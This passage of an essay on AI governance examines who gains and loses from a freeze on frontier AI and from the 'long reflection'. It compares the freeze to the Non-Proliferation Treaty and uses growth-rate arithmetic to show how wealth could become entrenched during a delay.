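China does support some joint work on safety. In September, it agreed with the US on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). When Presidents Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They also agreed to set up "minimum guardrails",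 though Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). None of these agreements commits either country to slowing down.

Countries without frontier AI developers have mostly asked for access to the technology and a say in its rules. In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese-drafted UN resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. That September, a UN advisory body reported that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Caixin's *APEC领导人如何看待AI产业发展？* (2026) reports that participants at the 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific economies were still discussing how developing countries and small firms could share in the gains from AI.

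China presents itself as these countries' advocate. In July, Xi announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, calls the organization a public good. China also proposed a summit statement that linked wider use of AI with safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). But China has frontier laboratories, so under a freeze its position would be closer to that of France in 1968 than to Kenya's.

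Kenya might still gain from a freeze. If the freeze prevented a disaster that would have struck everyone, Kenyans would benefit as much as Californians. But they would also wait longer for better medical and farming software, and a Kenyan company that hoped to build a frontier model might lose the chance while the freeze lasted.

### A draft treaty and its hidden cut-off

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, published a detailed draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, as well as research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

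Owners could keep their existing chips, but any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

The draft agreement sets the same limit on training for the United States as for Kenya. But a company might already have a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. If the model counted as safe, the company could continue to sell it, while a newcomer could use at most a fiftieth as much computing to train its own. Better algorithms might have made up the difference, but the draft restricts research on them. The date the agreement took effect would therefore work much like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967, before which a state must have exploded a nuclear device to count as a nuclear-weapon state.

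Existing chips would also matter, because a country with 25 times as many as another could run 25 times as many copies of a permitted model for research, business or its army. Monitoring would show how the chips were used but would not change who owned them.

The draft could still be a good idea. If superintelligence might kill everyone, as the institute believes, an unequal freeze could be far better for Kenya than an open race. But even if Kenya would be better off in absolute terms, that doesn't settle what the countries that kept the best models should give the others.

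### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, expensive plants to produce. Anyone who has an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy them almost for free. Chinese developers have released many strong models for anyone to download, although Anthropic says they have begun keeping their best ones private. These releases would make a freeze less unequal, since a Kenyan company could keep a downloaded model just as an American company kept its own. But governments could not take back a dangerous model once it had spread.

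Governments own nuclear weapons, but companies own most advanced AI, which makes it harder to say what each country has. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Malaysia might count such a data centre as its own, the United States might claim control over the chips, and China might want its companies' access protected. Each answer would give different national quotas. A freeze would also enrich some companies' shareholders, who are not the same people as the citizens of the country that negotiated it.

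The largest difference between the NPT and an AI freeze is in civilian use. The NPT can offer nuclear power to countries that give up the bomb because inspectors can usually tell a power programme from a weapons programme, though uranium enrichment blurs the line. With AI, the same model may serve both civilian and harmful purposes. Anthropic reports that with access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could use the same skill to find and exploit bugs. Withholding a model for safety therefore also withholds its civilian benefits.

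### What the others could get in return

In 2024, Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", an AI counterpart to the nuclear bargain. The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI together, share its benefits with countries that joined and stop outsiders from undermining the rules. The UN advisory body proposed a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing, data and training.

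Computing may be the easiest benefit to measure. If the United States reserved 5% of a data centre the size of Colossus 2 for researchers in other countries, they would have the equivalent of about 57,000 H100s, or 70% of what Huawei has at the site that Cottier and Bye examined. But the owner can withdraw remote access, so a government that fell out with Washington could lose it overnight. Chips on the recipient's own soil would be harder to cut off, but also harder for inspectors to monitor.

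Sharing AI models raises a similar problem. A country that uses a frontier model through its developer's servers gets most of the practical benefit, and the developer can still block misuse, but the country stays dependent on the developer. If the developer handed over the weights, the country would be independent, but it could also strip out the safeguards.

The NPT shows the danger of giving up a right in exchange for a promise with no deadline, whatever the promised compensation. Countries that gave up the right to train frontier models could insist on a fixed term, renewable by majority vote. This would preserve the leverage that non-nuclear states gave up in 1995, when they agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely. But governments might prepare for a race as the expiry date approached.

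Alternatively, the freeze could be permanent but favour the leading countries less each year. The share of computing reserved for other countries might start at 5% and rise by two percentage points a year, reaching 25% after ten years. The leading countries could then keep the freeze for as long as safety required, but they would have less reason to prolong it to protect their lead.

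## The long reflection: postponing choices about humanity's future

A freeze on AI might last a few years, until people could control stronger models. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a much longer wait, called the long reflection. Humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe, then work out what it values before doing anything it could not undo. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists suggested lengths from centuries to perhaps a million years. Over such periods, even a small advantage in wealth could become overwhelming.

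### What would wait

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord, who devised the reversal test with Nick Bostrom, described a plan with three phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", in which the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then reflects, and acts on its conclusions only afterwards. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes Ord's remark that security would give people "room to breathe". In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson quotes the plan at length and then attacks it.

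By Ord's test, an action must wait if it could plausibly lock in a large part of humanity's future. He mentions genetic enhancement and letting people adopt new biological forms. MacAskill adds settling other star systems.

In 2018 MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. He hoped that very well-informed people, some of them intellectually enhanced, would converge on an answer. But Stocker points out in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that enhancing people is one of the choices the reflection is supposed to postpone.

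### MacAskill's more recent views

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines this as a state of society "on track for a near-best future", whatever that future turns out to be. He compares humanity to a teenager who does not know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

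His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments win over time. He also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn. The list has no rule about who would own the abundance.

In an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill said that he was "very pro distribution of power" (Wiblin, 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*). Many people who worry about existential risk disagree, because they think only a few actors, or even one, could guide the world through a dangerous period. MacAskill replies that any single actor probably has mistaken moral views, and that a person with total power is less likely to correct them.

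MacAskill would therefore prefer that a coalition of democracies, rather than the United States alone, build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Any one democracy might become authoritarian, but five probably would not all do so. Wiblin objected that the coalition would have to get rid of its competitors, which sounded like preparation for a power grab. MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension".

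MacAskill also expects people to hand over more and more of their decisions to AI systems. A handful of companies currently determine the character of those systems, so if he is right, these companies could shape a debate among 10 billion people without outvoting anyone.

The debate may also be much shorter than 10,000 years. Torges (2026) reports in *How long is the long reflection?* that people in the field now take seriously the idea that it might last only weeks or months, because AI could do much of the thinking. Torges thinks AI can greatly speed up learning facts, but that people change their values at a human pace.

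### The rules in the meantime

Someone has to govern during the long reflection. Ord wants only "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill goes a little further and would prevent any one culture from gaining the economic or military power to conquer the rest. He suggests that this might require limits on the size of a country's population, which he compares to antitrust law.

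*The long reflection as the great stagnation* quotes this passage and objects that antitrust law does not forbid a company from becoming a monopoly by making better products. The essay adds that the United States and its allies may already be strong enough to conquer the world, so the limit might force the United States to stop immigration immediately.

Even if such a limit worked, it would apply only to the very strongest. A family could own a hundred times as much as its neighbours without being able to conquer anyone. Without an additional rule about ownership, existing property law would still determine who gets what.

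### When money can buy talent

Ownership could matter more than it does now if AI replaces human labour. Rich people today can easily buy factories but often struggle to hire very able people, who are scarce, hard for outsiders to recognise and often committed to their own projects. AI systems can be copied, so if they did every job better and more cheaply than people, anyone with enough computing power could run thousands of copies of a first-rate researcher. Capital (factories, data centres, software and the money to buy them) could then produce without workers what now requires them.

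People who work for a living would meanwhile lose their bargaining power. Hale thought that workers' pay depends on their ability to withhold labour, and a strike puts little pressure on employers who don't need the strikers. Governments would have less reason to educate citizens or keep them content, because the economy and perhaps the army could run without them. A basic income might keep everyone comfortable, but the recipients would depend on the payer's goodwill or on their own votes to keep it. A poor person with unusual ability could not easily overtake a rich person who could rent more capable AI by the hour. On this argument, the people who own capital when AI replaces labour may keep their lead indefinitely.

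Even in a very rich world, the lead seems to matter for decisions that everyone has to share. If one group wants to leave the other planets as wilderness and another wants to build on them, it matters a great deal which group owns more. A common reply is that the lead wouldn't matter in such a world, but that seems right only about comfort, since someone who owns half a planet lives about as well as someone who owns a whole one.

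Many landowners and industrialists thought their position was permanent, then lost it to a new technology. Large companies still lose to start-ups with far less money. But start-ups usually win because of talented people, and AI would let companies buy that advantage. Small firms could rent the same AI researchers, but fewer of them, so the advantage of larger firms would depend largely on whether 1,000 copies achieve much more than ten.

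The strongest objection is that capital gives its owner power only while somebody enforces the owner's title. A government with an army of machines, or whoever controlled the machines, might ignore shareholders' claims. It is also unclear which kinds of capital would gain, since plentiful data centres could earn very little while the owners of scarce land and energy grew rich. So the argument gives good reason to expect entrenchment, but today's shareholders may not be the ones who benefit.

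### Sixty to forty after thirty years

Suppose two groups of equal size own all the world's capital. The first has 60 units, which grow at 10% a year, and the second has 40, which grow at 5%. After thirty years:

- first group = 60 × 1.10^30 ≈ 1,047
- second group = 40 × 1.05^30 ≈ 173

The split has gone from 60–40 to about 86–14, and after a century it would be more than 99 to 1. The second group is still over four times richer than when it started, so it has gained in absolute terms while losing ground relative to the first, like the non-nuclear states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

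The split changes only because the growth rates differ. If both groups' holdings grew at 10%, the split would stay at 60–40. If the groups began with 50 units each but their holdings grew at 10% and 5%, the split would end at about 80–20.

Whether the change is fair depends on what causes the difference. Both groups might earn 10%, but the second might spend half its return each year on holidays. Or the best investments might be shares in private companies that will not sell to the second group. The figures are the same in both cases, but the second group has a much better complaint if companies refuse to sell to it.

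Over a very long reflection, even tiny differences in growth rates become decisive. If the first group's holdings grew only 0.1% a year faster than the second's, the first group would own more than 99.99% of everything after 10,000 years. In the original example, six months would move the split only from 60–40 to about 61–39.

Even a short reflection may not be harmless, because if AI can fit centuries of thought into a year, it may speed up economic growth in a similar way. Suppose the first group's holdings doubled every two months and the second's every four. After one year the split would be 92–8. The effect of a delay depends on how much growth takes place before the decision, not on how many months pass.

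A larger fortune also leaves its owner better off if talks fail, so the first group would do better in any later negotiation even if its arguments were no better.

### Who could end the wait

Hanson doubts that Ord's minimal set of binding rules would be enough. Preventing a nuclear war means constraining a few governments, but ordinary choices about work, families and technology add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing those changes for centuries would take coordination so strong and intrusive that it would amount to a world government.

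He also expects people to get used to a world where little changes, and many to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group that liked things as they were could block that, perhaps forever.

The voting rule would determine who has this veto. If 67 of 100 delegates must agree to end the reflection, any 34 can prolong it indefinitely. If 67 must agree to renew it, 34 delegates who expect to do best in a race for other planets can end it. *Why viatopia is important* describes a mechanism from MacAskill in which a global constitutional convention repeatedly extends itself as it finds more to consider. Requiring a simple majority for each extension would give neither side a built-in veto, but it wouldn't settle who gets to send delegates.

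Stocker argues that the reflection could not begin until somebody had made the choices it was meant to examine. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Either would be a momentous and possibly irreversible political decision.

Keeping the reflection going would be hard too. The first group to reach the stars could gain so much that it would be tempted to leave early, and others who expected this would try to leave first. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back. He goes too far when he suggests that the reflection would have no chance of being completed if people knew they could gain by defecting. Countries have had similar reasons to build nuclear weapons, yet only nine have them, partly because of inspections and alliances. But those who ran the inspections and commanded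 the police during a reflection would hold enormous power, which they would lose when it ended.

Incumbents might also benefit without force or fraud. Aristotle, whom MacAskill calls incredibly smart and morally committed, defended slavery in a society that relied on it. Stocker asks whether the philosophers of the long reflection might defend their own society just as blindly. They might find it easy to justify existing fortunes if those fortunes paid for their universities.

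*The long reflection as the great stagnation* raises the related worry that if the economy stopped growing, one person could gain only at another's expense, so people would put their effort into politics. Moral arguments would help them compete, and the debate would reward whoever made the best case for getting a larger share. The essay concedes that MacAskill does not clearly rule out growth, but any limit on growth would increase this pressure.

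### People who would die waiting

Waiting also does harm that has little to do with property. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers when to launch superintelligence, a choice that would probably come before any long reflection. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might prevent such deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

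In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, unless it kills everyone at once. Launching it now increases life expectancy if:

- (1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any chance of catastrophe below about 97%. But Bostrom counts only people already alive, while MacAskill's case for waiting rests on the billions of years that may follow. Bostrom also does not always favour an immediate launch. When safety research can reduce the danger, the best choice in his models is often a short pause, typically of months or a few years, once the technology is ready. He also warns that governments might enforce a pause with a strong control apparatus, or extend it until it became a permanent ban.

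The best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. A healthy 25-year-old has a 99% chance of living that long, so waiting raises her chance of seeing a successful launch from 90% to 94%. For a sick 75-year-old with a 50% chance of living ten more years, waiting lowers that chance from 90% to about 48%.

Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable should also prefer an earlier date, other things being equal, because they have less to lose and more to gain. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay. He leaves aside whether the leading country or the developers would take most of the benefits, which the poor would need to know before agreeing to the risk.

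How much people lose from delay depends only loosely on their wealth. A dying billionaire loses far more from a ten-year delay than a healthy student does, although the billionaire's heirs may benefit.

How many people would die because of the long reflection depends on whether it postpones life-extending medicine. MacAskill's 2018 version begins only after humanity has far more advanced technology, so cures for most diseases might already exist. But Stocker thinks very long lifespans are the sort of change the reflection would need to examine. Without them, a 10,000-year reflection would involve some 500 generations making sacrifices for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the Pyramids. If people lived through the whole reflection, those who owned the largest fortunes at the start might still own them at the end, since their estates would not pass to heirs or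 be taxed at death.

### Whether deciding now would be fairer

A supporter of the long reflection can answer that the people who hold power today would also control any decision made today. Delay is biased against the weak only if it leaves them in a worse position than an early decision would.

MacAskill compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, which fixed a process for making decisions and left room to experiment. The delegates also postponed a decision, by barring Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808. Compared with an immediate ban, this was a disaster for everyone traders shipped to America in those years, but the delegates were unlikely to agree to such a ban. A committee draft from August 1787 would have stopped Congress from ever prohibiting the trade. If that was the real alternative, delay was better for enslaved people, even though the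 delegates did not choose it mainly for their sake.

So the reply is sound in principle, but whether it succeeds depends on what would change during the wait. In the example of the two groups, suppose they will eventually divide the rest of the solar system in proportion to their wealth. The second group gets 40% if they decide now and 14% if they wait thirty years. Delay therefore leaves it worse off unless reflection makes the first group generous enough to give up at least 26 of its 86 percentage points, or about 30% of its share.

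It is a lot to ask wealthy people to give away their wealth, but people's moral views can change enormously, as they have about slavery. However, MacAskill's own view of power suggests that people who face little opposition may reflect badly. If so, a delay that concentrates wealth also makes its owners less likely to give it away.

The result is quite different if each person has one vote and money can buy few votes. The two groups are the same size, so each has half the votes now and in thirty years. The second group could then welcome the delay, because it would become richer without losing political power. The reply therefore works best where political power does not depend on wealth. If the argument about labour-replacing AI is right, wealth and political power may become harder to separate.

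Some choices can be postponed for longer than others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which challenges people can leave for superintelligence to help with, and separately discuss those that arise early and those where the opportunity to act closes early. The opportunity to set a rule for ownership during the reflection seems to close early. Today's powerful would set that rule too, but at 60–40 nobody can be sure whose holdings will grow fastest, so some of the better-off may want insurance. They would have less reason to want it at 86–14, when they would know that they had won.

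### Ownership during the wait

The simplest interim arrangement is to leave ownership unchanged. Another is to give everyone equal provisional shares in a common pool and decide on permanent ownership later. A third lets people keep their holdings but gives public notice that a later decision may revise them. Here is how the two groups would stand after thirty years, if the pool grew at 7.5% a year and the notice did not affect anyone's investments:

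| Arrangement | First group | Second group | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership unchanged | 1,047 | 173 | 86–14 |
| Equal shares in a common pool | 438 | 438 | 50–50 |
| Holdings kept, with any gain in relative share returned | 732 | 488 | 60–40 |

Leaving ownership unchanged requires no new institutions, and owners would go on investing much as before. During a six-month reflection at ordinary growth rates, this would do little harm. Over decades, though, owners would gain from every extension and could use some of their gains to argue for another.

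Equal provisional shares would remove that incentive and give an income to people whose labour had lost its value. Sanders's proposed fund would do something similar with half the stock of AI companies, though only for Americans. The pool would not have to be especially well run, since growth of just over 4% a year would make the second group as rich as under the existing rules.

The shares would have to stay in the pool, since separate holdings of 50 units each would drift to 80–20. The pool's managers would therefore control all the world's capital, which is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's wish to distribute power. The arrangement would also be an immense redistribution, made before the debate meant to establish whether it was just. After thirty years, people would have planned their lives around their shares, so calling the shares provisional might not make them easier to take back.

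Public notice avoids some of these problems. Suppose the law lets people keep and use what they have, but states from the first day that a group whose share of the total has risen by the end may have to return the increase. The expectations of anyone who invested after that day would carry less weight, like those of a buyer who knows that a tribe has a claim to the farm. In the example, the first group would hand over 315 units and still have 12 times what it began with.

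A precise rule like this would frighten investors less than a vague warning that everything might change, but it would still weaken their incentive to invest. If the groups expect to divide the total 60–40 whatever happens, the first keeps only 60 cents of each extra dollar it creates, and the second only 40. A milder rule could return half of the increase and leave more reason to invest.

Collecting the money would be harder than writing the rule, because after thirty years the first group would own 86% of everything and might refuse to pay. Collecting every year would be safer, with the money held in a trust that neither group could spend or vote with until the reflection was over. The first payment would be 1.2 of the first group's 66 units, so the group would have much less reason to fight it than a single bill for 315 units.
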